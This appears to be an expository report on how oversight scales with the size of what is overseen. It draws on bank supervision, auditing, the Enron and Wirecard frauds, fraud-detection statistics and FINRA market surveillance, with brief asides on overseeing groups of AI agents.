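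Checkers' independence matters as much as their skill. The colleges in Gujarat had little reason to try to please anyone, since they could not compete for the audits they were checking. The 1,500 people in Boeing's unit all had the same employer, so pressure to meet a deadline could affect many of them at once. Adding another 1,500 would not have helped much. US company auditors are in a similar position. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal did not become law.

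Aircraft certification can't fully copy Gujarat, because few people outside Boeing know its planes well enough to replace its inspectors. But the FAA could insist on a say in those inspectors' pay and promotion, and re-inspect a random sample of the planes they pass, without notice.

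## Must oversight grow with the size of what is overseen?

Oversight usually grows with an organization, but more slowly. In records of companies, government agencies, banks and audits, the scaling exponent mostly lies between about 0.4 and 1, so large organizations tend to have fewer overseers for their size than small ones. That doesn't prove that this smaller share is enough, because the records show only what people spent on oversight and leave out most of the checking organizations do on themselves.

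### Why the work could grow with the square of size

*How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?* (Yang, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) models the need for regulation as a result of the harm that members of a system do to one another. Two employees may quarrel or duplicate each other's work, and two proteins in a cell may interfere with each other. If each pair of members has a probability μ of clashing, a system with f working members has about μf²/2 clashes, so doubling the number of members roughly quadruples the clashes.

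A company can deal with a clash between two people in three ways. It can tolerate the damage, pay a manager to prevent it, or move the two people to different departments. Each option has a cost, and the model selects the combination with the largest net benefit.

Suppose first that a company relies on managers alone. If each manager can prevent θ clashes, the number of managers it needs is about

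r = μf² / 2θ

Yang and colleagues give an example in which a fifth of all pairs of workers clash, a manager can prevent ten clashes, and a manager costs half as much as a worker produces. With 100 workers there are 990 clashes, which take 99 managers to prevent. With 200 workers there are 3,980 clashes, which take 398 managers. Their pay uses up almost everything the workers produce, so a company run this way can't grow beyond about 200 workers.

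Departments remove this limit. If the company divides its workers into teams of ten who deal only with each other, each team has 45 pairs and about nine clashes, so one manager per team is enough. The company then needs 20 managers for 200 workers and 40 for 400. The model therefore predicts an exponent near 2 when everyone mixes freely and near 1 when compartments keep people apart. (Real teams also have to work with other teams, which the model assumes away.)

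The same distinction applies to groups of AI agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training such groups with shared rewards, compares the number of pairs of agents that message each other with two extremes. That number would grow with the size of the group with an exponent of about 1 if every message passed through one central agent, and about 2 if every agent messaged every other. The paper also reports an exponent of 0.41 for organizations of one to eight agents, but it measures growth in the lines of code they produced, not in the oversight they needed.

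### Managers, lawyers and bacteria

Yang and colleagues compared the model with data on very different systems. In small bacteria, where most proteins can drift into contact with any other, the number of genes that control other genes grows with an exponent of 1.65. In large bacteria, which have some internal separation, the exponent is 1.37. Across 422 US metropolitan areas, the number of lawyers grows with the working population, with an exponent of 1.28.

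Exponents are lower in organizations with departments. The number of managers grows with the number of employees with an exponent of 0.94 in US federal agencies, 0.91 in Norwegian companies, 0.85 in US universities and 0.72 in South Korean companies. At 0.72, a company with ten times as many employees has about five times as many managers, so each manager is responsible for nearly twice as many people on average.

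The ranking fits the model, since the systems whose parts mix most freely have the highest exponents. But Yang and colleagues relied on general descriptions of how compartmentalized each system is instead of measuring it. The model also predicts an exponent of 1 for organizations with departments, while the exponents for managers are all significantly lower. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because large organizations benefit from economies of scale, which is plausible, but the basic model doesn't predict how large those economies should be.

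It is also unclear how well the numbers of managers and lawyers measure oversight. Managers spend much of their time directing work instead of checking it. Lawyers draft contracts and argue cases for paying clients. A New York law firm may have clients all over the country, so the exponent for cities may partly reflect where lawyers choose to set up offices. Wikipedia's administrators are a closer match to an oversight body, because they can block users and delete pages. Their number grows with the number of people who contribute to an article, with an exponent of 0.78.

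### Supervising larger banks

Better evidence on external oversight comes from the Federal Reserve, whose bank supervisors record the hours they spend on each bank. In slides for *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2016) gave an exponent of 0.62 for hours against a bank's assets. At that exponent, a bank twice as large gets about 54% more hours, since 2^0.62 is 1.54. (The researchers' own summary for a New York Fed blog, Liberty Street Economics' *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), says 62% more, which is the exponent read as a percentage.)

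In the full paper, Eisenbach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.96 when they compared banks with one another and 0.68 when they followed the same banks over time. They also found that the fees another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, sets to cover its costs grow with an exponent of 0.7. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021), a later version of the research, again reports 0.96, across about 770 banks from 1998 to 2014. The figure falls to 0.82 after allowing separately for the extra attention that banks with at least $10 billion in assets receive. The early figure of 0.62 is therefore too low to describe how hours differ between small and large banks.

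To estimate how many hours of supervision a bank needs, rather than how many it gets, Eisenbach and colleagues used differences in supervision that had little to do with the bank's own condition. For example, a bank gets fewer hours when other banks in its Federal Reserve district are in trouble and take up the supervisors' time. From these differences, they estimated how much an extra hour reduces the chance of trouble, and then how fast hours must rise with a bank's size to keep that chance the same.

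The exponent relating the hours needed to a bank's assets is 0.52 when trouble is defined as severe stress, which covers failure and the two worst supervisory ratings. It is 0.60 for failure alone and 0.76 for very low profits, though the last figure is not significantly below 1. With an exponent of 0.6, a bank with 1,000 times the assets needs about 63 times the hours to be equally safe.

Supervisors spend more than that on large banks because they want large banks to be safer than small ones. A large bank's failure can damage the whole economy, so a chance of failure that is tolerable at a small bank may be unacceptable at a large one.

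These savings come from the size of each bank, so a thousand more banks of the same size and riskiness would need a thousand times the hours of one. At an exponent of 0.6, splitting a bank into two equal halves raises the hours needed by 32%, and splitting it into 1,000 equal parts multiplies them by nearly 16. An overseer of AI agents could expect similar savings only if it could examine a large group of agents as a single system.

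### When the largest banks get more attention

The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by roughly half after the 2007–09 financial crisis, but the extra hours of supervision went to the largest banks. After allowing for a bank's size and risk, hours rose by about 90% at banks with at least $10 billion in assets and fell by more than 20% at smaller ones.

Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this shift increased the average risk across all banks. Without it, a small bank's chance of being under severe stress the following year would have been 1.1 percentage points lower, and a large bank's 0.12 points higher. The average across all banks would have been 0.9 points lower, which is a large difference given that the average chance over the whole period was about 5%.

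The shift may still have been justified, because the average counts a bank with $2 billion in assets as heavily as one with $2 trillion. If banks are weighted by their assets, the shift made almost no difference to the chance of severe stress, and someone who thinks a giant bank's failure is even worse than its size suggests might well approve of the shift. But supervisors of small banks had less time for each one, and more of those banks got into trouble as a result.

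There were probably too few supervisors. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that bank distress would have been about 10% lower during the crisis and its aftermath if the Federal Reserve had had its 2014 staffing in 2007. They also roughly calculate that a 1% budget increase for the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators would cost $47 million a year and reduce expected bankruptcy costs by about $270 million. If that is even roughly right, the recorded hours were fewer than the job warranted, and an exponent calculated from them partly reflects that shortage.

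### Auditing larger companies

Auditors' hours grow even more slowly with the size of the client. In *An Exploratory Analysis of the Determinants of Audit Engagement Resource Allocations*, Bell, Knechel and Willingham (1994) studied 249 audits that a large accounting firm carried out from 1986 to 1989. They found that hours grew as the client's assets to the power of 0.44. On average, the largest tenth of clients had 764 times the assets of the smallest tenth (about $1 billion against $1.3 million), but their audits took only 22 times the hours (5,700 against 257).

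However, a single exponent describes these audits poorly. Bell and colleagues got a better fit from two straight lines, one for clients with less than $25 million in assets and one for the rest. Above $25 million, each additional $1 million of assets added about 4.4 hours of audit work. Among the largest tenth of clients, that is equivalent to an exponent of nearly 0.8. Extending the 0.44 to much larger companies would therefore underestimate the hours their audits take. The audits are also nearly 40 years old, and the work has changed since then.

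For auditors too, it matters whether clients get larger or more numerous. *Economies of Scale in the Audit Market* (Albrecht, Miller and Murphy, 2022) measures how the audit fee per million dollars of client assets changes as an audit firm takes on more clients. The fee falls at first because the firm can reuse its training, software and procedures. The savings shrink quickly after between four and 20 publicly traded clients, depending on how the market is defined, and in most cases the average fee then levels off. Once it does, auditing twice as many similar clients costs about twice as much.

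### What a thousandfold growth would mean

Small differences between exponents lead to very large differences in oversight when a population grows a lot. The table shows how much oversight would increase if what it covers grew a thousandfold.

| What grows | Measure of size | Exponent | Increase after thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit hours | Client's assets | 0.44 | 21 times |
| Bank supervision hours, 2016 slides | Bank's assets | 0.62 | 72 times |
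| Managers in South Korean companies | Employees | 0.72 | 145 times |
| Managers in Norwegian companies | Employees | 0.91 | 540 times |
| Managers in US federal agencies | Employees | 0.94 | 660 times |
| Bank supervision hours, later estimate | Bank's assets | 0.96 | 760 times |
| Lawyers in US cities | Working population | 1.28 | 6,900 times |

If the 1,000 AI systems in the earlier example grew to 1 million, the ten overseers would grow to about 720 at an exponent of 0.62, 6,600 at 0.94 and 69,000 at 1.28. Even the uncertainty in a single estimate matters. The 95% confidence interval for South Korean companies, 0.70 to 0.78, corresponds to between 126 and 219 times as many overseers.

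Nearly all of these exponents come from comparing large and small organizations, not from following one organization as it grows a thousandfold, and the two methods can give very different results. Comparing different banks suggests that when a bank's assets grow tenfold, the hours supervisors spend on it rise about ninefold, while following the same banks over time suggests a rise of less than fivefold. This may be because a bank can grow faster than its supervisors can hire.

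The amount of oversight can also change in organizations of all sizes at once. Suppose a university doubles in size. At an exponent of 0.85, it would employ 80% more managers. If universities of every size also came to employ 50% more managers than before, this one would have 2.7 times as many as it started with. Someone who had watched only that university would calculate an exponent of about 1.4 and conclude that management has to grow faster than size.

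Yang and colleagues note that regulatory costs have risen over time in many kinds of organizations, including universities, and that their comparison can't explain why. In *What Leads to Administrative Bloat?* (2024), Yang and Grenier later proposed a model of how administrative cost and waste change over time. If some of the managers in these records are unnecessary, the exponents may overstate the need for management in some places. The number of bank supervisors may instead understate the need for supervision, because there is a shortage of them.

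### The checking that the overseen pay for

An outside overseer can be very small if the organization it oversees does most of the checking itself. Bell and colleagues report that companies were expanding their internal audit departments and that large clients were becoming less willing to pay outside auditors to test routine transactions. Albrecht and colleagues cite research suggesting that large companies are more likely to have strong internal controls. Part of the saving in outside auditors' hours may therefore come from work that clients now pay their own employees to do.

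A company's own checking could far exceed that of its outside auditors. The smallest clients in the 1994 study needed 257 hours of outside auditing each. Suppose they did no checking of their own, and that total checking has to grow in proportion to assets. A client with 764 times the assets would then need about 196,000 hours. The outside auditors supplied 5,700 of these, which leaves about 190,000 for the client, or the work of 100 full-time employees. This is only an illustration, and the real figure could be much lower. But the outside auditors' timesheets would be the same either way, so we can't use them to determine whether total checking grows with an exponent of 0.44 or in proportion to assets.

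For Boeing, we know how many people worked on certification both inside and outside the government. Counting only the government's staff would miss 97% of them.

Supervision also seems to impose a hidden cost on banks. Eisenbach and colleagues found that more supervision made a bank more likely to have unusually high operating expenses, which they interpret as the cost of compliance. A supervisor who spends an hour asking for a report may create many hours of work for the people who write it.

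Ordinary employees also do some of this work. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why large organizations feel more bureaucratic even though they have fewer managers per employee. Their data include the number of managers but not the time other employees spend filling in forms and seeking approval. An outside body's exponent can therefore be well below 1 while the exponent for all checking is 1 or higher.

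### Variety may matter more than number

The amount of oversight an organization needs may depend less on how many members it has than on how many different things can go wrong. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, made this argument in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called it the law of requisite variety. Suppose that a system faces D different kinds of disturbance, each of which calls for a different response, and that a regulator has R responses available. The number of different outcomes, O, then can't be reduced below

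O ≥ D / R

If 100 kinds of problem can arise and an overseer has only 20 responses, at least five different outcomes will occur, even if she always chooses the best response. To get the outcome she wants every time, she needs 100 responses. The number she needs doesn't depend directly on how many members the system has.

Some responses work for many problems, which reduces the variety of responses an overseer needs. An inspector who can close any dangerous building site doesn't need a separate response to each hazard. But closing a site because of one missing handrail is expensive, and an inspector who can tell a missing handrail from a collapsing crane can choose a more proportionate response.

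Some evidence supports Ashby. Yang and colleagues measured how evenly an organization's workers are spread across occupations and compared this with the number of managers. Federal agencies and industries with a wider mix of occupations tended to have more managers than their size predicted. The correlation was 0.59 for industries and 0.20 for agencies, so the mix of occupations accounted for about 35% of the variation that size left unexplained in industries and 4% in agencies. Part of this correlation may arise because hiring more kinds of managers makes the mix of occupations more diverse.

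Bank supervision shows a similar pattern. In their 2016 paper, Eisenbach and colleagues found that a bank with twice as many legal entities received about 20% more supervisory hours than one with the same assets and rating. The number of employees made little difference after they controlled for assets. Two measures of balance-sheet complexity also had no significant effect, so not every kind of variety seems to add work, or at least not work that supervisors do.

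If variety determines how much oversight is needed, oversight can grow more slowly than size, because variety does too. *Scaling Laws for Function Diversity and Specialization* (2022), by largely the same researchers as the model of clashes, reports that the number of different functions grows more slowly than size in bacteria, federal agencies, universities, companies and cities. A large company's next accountant will probably do much the same job as its current ones, and can make many of the same mistakes.

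Ashby's law is about the range of responses an overseer needs, not the work of carrying them out. A million identical boilers that can break down in three ways require only three repair procedures, but someone still has to visit every boiler that breaks. The variety of cases determines how many kinds of expertise an oversight body needs, and their number largely determines how many hours. The number matters much less if one action can fix every case, as when a software update repairs a fault in every copy of a program.

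Variety can also increase when the number of members stays the same. A tax evader who knows what examiners look for has a reason to invent a scheme they haven't seen, whereas boiler faults don't change in response to what engineers learn to repair. An oversight body that faces deliberate evasion may therefore need new responses every year, even if the population it oversees hasn't grown.

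## Why do auditors miss coordinated deception?

Auditors compare a company's records with supporting evidence, so people who control both can make them match. When insiders and outside partners forge the evidence together, every record in the auditor's sample passes, and a larger sample doesn't help. Auditors have also missed deception they could have found, sometimes because they didn't want to lose the client. Employees, journalists, investors and regulators together expose far more large frauds than auditors do.

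### When every record in the sample passes

Suppose 1,000 of a company's 10,000 invoices are for sales that never happened, and an auditor examines 300 at random. About 30 of those will be fake. For each invoice, she looks for a contract and a delivery note, then writes to the customer to confirm the amount. If a sales manager invented the sales on his own, the customers will reply that they owe nothing. But if the customers are in on the fraud, their replies will match the invoices, and every fake she examines will pass, even if she checks all 10,000 invoices.

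The sample can even do harm, because 300 clean results make the auditor more confident in accounts that are false.

Collusion also defeats the controls inside a company. Many companies have one employee order goods, a second confirm their arrival and a third pay for them. If each lets a false invoice through 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, only one false invoice in 1,000 gets past all three. If the three share the proceeds, every false invoice gets through.

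US auditing standards acknowledge that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive even in a properly conducted audit. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) quotes the head of one of the four largest accounting firms, who described an audit as confirming that a company's statements are accurate "based on information that the company itself provides".

### Enron

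Enron, an energy trading company, used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. US accounting rules let a company leave such a partnership off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled it and had put in money worth at least 3% of the partnership's assets. In 1997 Enron set up a partnership called Chewco, run by an employee who reported to Andrew Fastow, later the company's chief financial officer. A bank supplied what looked like the outside investment, but under a side agreement Enron provided $6.6 million in cash as security for it, so too little outside money was at risk to meet the 3% rule. Andersen, Enron's auditor, later told Congress that nobody had shown it the side agreement. When Enron corrected the error in November 2001, it erased $405 million of the profit it had reported for 1997 to 2000.

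From 1999 Fastow also ran two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron. Some of their deals appeared to protect Enron against losses on its investments. But the entities offering this protection depended largely on Enron's own shares to pay, so they could not cover the losses if Enron's share price fell too. The Powers report (2002), by a committee of Enron's directors, found that these deals had kept almost $1 billion of losses out of the accounts, and that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships.

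Enron's board set aside the company's code of conduct so that Fastow could run the partnerships, and relied on other executives and on Andersen to guard against the conflict of interest. A US Senate subcommittee's *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) found that in October 2000 directors had seen figures showing that affiliates off the company's balance sheet held $27 billion of its $60 billion in assets. The directors replied that managers and auditors had misled them, which was partly true, but they had seen enough to ask harder questions.

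Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. Andersen also billed $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and LJM deals, whose accounting it then had to judge. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed dropping Enron as a client but decided to keep it. Soon afterward, Andersen took an internal accounting expert off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. That October, as US regulators began asking questions, Andersen staff shredded documents on the audit.

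Only part of the Enron case involved hidden evidence. The side agreement could have deceived an honest auditor, but Andersen knew about the LJM partnerships and helped with their accounting.

The first public warning about Enron came from outside the company in September 2000, when the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal questioned how energy traders were calculating their profits. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, began betting against Enron that autumn. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman in August 2001 that the company might collapse in a wave of accounting scandals, but Enron's law firm saw no need for a full investigation. Dyck and colleagues credit the newspaper with exposing Enron because they look for whoever started the chain of events rather than the person who became famous for it.

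Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. In 2002 a jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice, which ended the firm's audits of public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a company near Munich, handled card payments for online shops. In countries where it had no license, it claimed to send customers to partner firms, which processed the payments and owed it a commission. The three main partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, supposedly produced most of Wirecard's profit. Wirecard said much of this money sat in trust accounts in Asia, as security in case shoppers demanded refunds. By the end of 2019 the accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's total assets.

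EY had audited Wirecard since 2009 and approved its accounts through 2018. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held money for Wirecard. EY had instead accepted documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee who supposedly managed the bank accounts. Checking a larger sample of payments would not have helped, because forgers could have supplied a document for each one.

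People outside the audit had raised the alarm well before then. Pav Gill, a Wirecard lawyer in Singapore, had investigated suspected forgery there, and his documents reached the Financial Times, which began publishing its findings in January 2019. Two months later, its reporters visited the address of a supposed business partner in the Philippines and found a family home.

The German financial regulator, BaFin, treated Wirecard's critics as suspects. In February 2019 it banned investors from taking new short positions in the company for two months, saying that the falling share price threatened market confidence. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Short sellers have a motive to spread false rumors, so it was reasonable to investigate them. But BaFin left it to a small private panel that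 checked company accounts for the state to find out whether the reports were true, and the panel assigned essentially one person to the case. Prosecutors dropped the investigation of the journalists in September 2020.

In October 2019, after the Financial Times published documents suggesting that many of the partners' customers didn't exist, Wirecard hired KPMG, another accounting firm, for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner business from 2016 to 2018 was real, because the partners and Wirecard had not supplied the records it needed. It also could not verify about €1 billion in the trust accounts. KPMG did not prove fraud, but it reported the missing evidence rather than leaving it to be cleared up later.

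By June 2020, Wirecard claimed that €1.9 billion of its money was in two banks in the Philippines. That month, both banks told EY, Wirecard's auditor, that the account documents were false. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion. Four days later it said that the money probably didn't exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

EY said that even a very thorough audit might not uncover a fraud involving so many people in different countries. That is true in general, but it is a weak defense here because a direct question to the banks exposed the fraud. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. The European Securities and Markets Authority,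 which coordinates the EU's market regulators, found in 2020 that BaFin and the private panel had failed to examine Wirecard's accounts properly. Germany replaced BaFin's president in 2021.

The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two others began in Munich in December 2022. By April 2026 five judges had heard more than 220 witnesses, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process*, and much of the evidence concerned shell companies in Asia that German investigators could not reach. Braun denies wrongdoing. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reports that he blames Jan Marsalek, his second-in-command, who fled to Russia. It also reports that about 50,000 shareholders will probably recover nothing.

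In September 2026 the judges said Braun's claim to be a victim was baseless, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The news agency dpa's *Wirecard* (2026) reports that in early December the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) adds that prosecutors will request sentences before the verdict, and that Braun wants a full day for his closing statement.

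### How much fraud goes undetected?

Enron and Wirecard are famous because someone exposed them, so they can't show how common such failures are. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected, using Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies. After it collapsed, these companies had to find new auditors. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors also had strong new reasons to look for similar fraud there.

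The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, each with more than $750 million in assets. It counts only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The companies began these frauds before they could have known about the extra scrutiny, so the scrutiny can't have deterred them.

The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients had been committing fraud as often as other companies. The second is that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud among them. If both hold, the detection rate in normal times is

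detection rate = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

If 2% of other companies and 6% of former Andersen clients were caught, for example, the detection rate would be one-third.

The result depends on how the researchers define fraud:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped expose | 21 | 29% |
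| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| All securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Cases in which the US markets regulator took action over accounting | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues prefer the first two types, because a new auditor is much more likely to notice false accounts than secret price-fixing, for example. Combining the two types gives a detection rate of 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives an estimate that 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in a given year (interval 7% to 14%).

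Evidence supports the first assumption, despite Andersen's reputation. By eight measures of actual or suspected misconduct, its clients were no more likely than others to have committed fraud between 1998 and 2000. There was also no significant difference between the two groups from 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded. If Andersen's clients had simply been more dishonest, a difference should have remained.

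The second assumption is almost certainly false, because even close scrutiny misses some fraud. About a quarter of former Andersen clients also kept the same lead auditor, who moved with them to a new firm. If some fraud at former Andersen clients stayed hidden, the true detection rate is below 33% and fraud is more common than the study estimates.

Other problems could make the estimate too high. A nervous new auditor may demand corrections that a calmer one would not, which would make normal detection look worse than it is. The 10% figure also comes from applying a detection rate based partly on corrected accounts to a much broader set of securities frauds. The study's own detection rate for those frauds is 47%, which would give about 7%. And the cases are alleged frauds that mostly ended in settlements, without proof that the companies had intended to deceive. It seems safe to conclude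 that a large share of corporate fraud goes undetected, but 10% is much less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

### Who finds the frauds that come to light?

In their 2009 paper, Dyck and colleagues examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. The companies themselves disclosed about 30% of the frauds, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152.

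| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for health or energy | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

When the researchers weighted frauds by the resulting fines and settlements, so that larger cases counted more, journalists' share rose to 24% and auditors' fell to 7%. These figures exclude frauds that auditors prevented or stopped early, because those never became public. Employees may also have secretly tipped off some of the journalists.

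Employees learn about fraud in the course of their work, while an outsider has to search for it. But of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. Under a US law on fraud against the government, someone who provides useful information can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for some of them.

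Auditors have almost the opposite incentive. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds were exposed some other way. Andersen even promoted a partner whom the SEC had suspended over the audit of another company, Waste Management. As in Gujarat, the company under audit paid the auditor, who could lose the job by reporting honestly.

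Tips are also the main way organizations discover smaller frauds committed by their own staff. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, internal audits 15% and external audits only about 2%, though 83% of the organizations had their financial statements externally audited. More than half of the tips came from employees and about a third from customers and vendors.

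This comparison is somewhat unfair to external auditors. They look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and the median loss in the survey was $104,000, which would hardly matter in the accounts of a large company. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements. The survey is also not a random sample, because each examiner described the largest case they had recently investigated. But even the frauds that external auditors found had typically lasted 18 months, compared with 12 for frauds uncovered by tips.

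Almost half of these frauds involved collusion, and their losses were much larger. The median loss was $55,000 for one person acting alone, $125,000 for two people, and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE suggests that groups can get around controls more easily, which fits the example of the three employees who approve each other's invoices. Larger thefts may also need more people.

### What the reforms changed

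Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB and gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of managers. It also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made executives personally certify their companies' accounts, and banned retaliation against employees who report fraud. A new auditing standard the same year required auditors to look for fraud more actively.

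Dyck and colleagues found that auditors exposed 24% of frauds after the reforms, up from 6% before, while the SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the law itself, because there were few cases and auditors who had watched Andersen collapse had good reason to be careful whatever the law said. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that protecting whistleblowers from retaliation led more employees to come forward.

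In 2010 Congress added rewards for people whose information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million. They can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, and the SEC had paid out more than $2 billion by 2024. These payments show that insiders are providing useful information, but not that companies now commit less fraud.

The reforms could be worthwhile even if they prevent only a small share of fraud. In their 2023 paper, Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that complying with Sarbanes-Oxley cost companies $19.9 billion a year, and they estimate that corporate fraud cost $254 billion in 2004. They calculate that the law would pay for itself if it reduced the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%, but they did not test whether it had done so.

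In 2021, Germany gave BaFin direct responsibility for examining suspicious accounts, with powers to search premises, and ended the private panel's role. Listed companies now have to change audit firms after ten years, and auditors face higher damages for negligence. In the United States, the PCAOB adopted a stricter standard in 2023 on checking balances with third parties. It requires auditors to confirm cash held by others, or to obtain equivalent evidence by directly accessing an outside source's records, and to control the process themselves. This standard addresses the weakness in the Wirecard audits, but no study has yet shown whether these newer rules help detect more fraud.

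### Which checks survive collusion?

A check can work despite collusion if it uses evidence the conspirators don't control. For example, an auditor can look up a bank's head office herself, rather than rely on contact details from the client, and ask whether an account exists. This can still fail if she reaches a corrupt employee. After Wirecard's collapse, the Philippine banks said junior employees had apparently helped produce some of the false documents. Asking the client to transfer a large sum to an account at a different bank is harder to fake, because the conspirators would need real money. An unannounced visit to a supposed business partner is also hard to fake.

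Another way is to give people inside and outside the organization a reason to speak up. Each new conspirator helps to hide a fraud but is one more person who might reveal it. If each has a 5% chance of talking in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is 14% with three conspirators and 79% with 30. Loyalty, fear and shared profits can make the real chances much lower. Employees who notice something odd without being part of the fraud can report it too. But tips are useful only if they reach someone other than the suspects. Watkins took her concerns to Enron's chairman, and Enron gave the inquiry to a law firm that had worked on some of the deals.

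Short sellers and journalists can gain from exposing a fraud, and they don't need the company's permission to investigate. A regulator can't simply believe them, since they may be wrong or lying, but it can use their claims to decide what to check. BaFin could have investigated possible market manipulation and also asked the banks about Wirecard's money.

New examiners can also help, as the discoveries among Andersen's former clients suggest. But a new auditor who accepts the same forged documents will reach the same conclusion as the old one. KPMG made progress by asking for proof that the partner business existed and reporting that it had not received any.

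Some of these checks take little work. By 2020, Wirecard's claim to have €1.9 billion in trust accounts depended on two banks, however many customers and payments its partners reported. An auditor could test the claim by contacting both banks, but she first had to recognize how much of the company's financial statements depended on their answers.

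## How do regulators watch markets that trade faster than people can follow?

Computers record nearly every order in the US stock market and search the records for signs of cheating. A few thousand people follow up on the results. This catches some cheats, usually months or years later. A faulty trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in minutes, so brokers and exchanges also use automatic limits that block orders or stop trading without waiting for a person.

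### From an order to an investigation

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, nonprofit body that oversees US brokers and answers to the SEC. It is responsible for about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It also watches trading on 35 stock and options exchanges for the organizations that run them.

Regulators rely mainly on the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders, quotes and trades in US stocks and options. When a fund sells 50,000 shares, its broker may split the order into hundreds of pieces, send them to ten exchanges, and change or cancel many of them within a second. The broker and the exchanges each report what they did with every piece. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that the system gives each event an identifier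 and links the events into a chain, so an investigator can follow the order from beginning to end. Before the CAT, regulators had to assemble such chains from several incompatible sources, which was slow and caused errors.

Software then searches the data for suspicious patterns. In ThinkAdvisor's *AI Will Transform Surveillance Programs Eventually* (2019), a FINRA official describes one search that covers wash sales, in which someone trades with himself to make a stock look actively traded, and trades that two parties arranged in advance. Analysts check whether each match has an innocent explanation. If they can't find one, FINRA questions the brokers and investigates. It can punish its own members, but it has to refer cases against anyone else to the SEC or another agency.

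Investigators also have to find out who placed the orders. In January 2026 the SEC let the exchanges remove customers' names and addresses from the CAT. A code still lets investigators follow one customer across several brokers, but they must ask a broker who the customer is.

FINRA has replaced 11 sets of its fixed rules with eight deep learning models, according to its *Deep Learning* (2022). The models learn from examples to recognize manipulation, much as other software learns to recognize images. People still review everything the models flag and decide when to retrain them. Staff named three difficulties: the volume of data is hard to process, some kinds of manipulation are so rare that there are few examples to learn from, and nobody can check a learned model line by line as they could a rule.

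### More events, but not more cases

The table combines FINRA's *Key Statistics*, its annual report for 2025 and the staffing history in FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026).

| Year | Market events processed per day | Budgeted staff | Cases referred to other authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 337 billion | 3,736 | 1,651 |
| 2022 | 521 billion | 3,980 | 1,615 |
| 2023 | 546 billion | 4,200 | 1,935 |
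| 2024 | 716 billion | 4,342 | 1,369 |
| 2025 | 885 billion | 4,382 | 1,729 |

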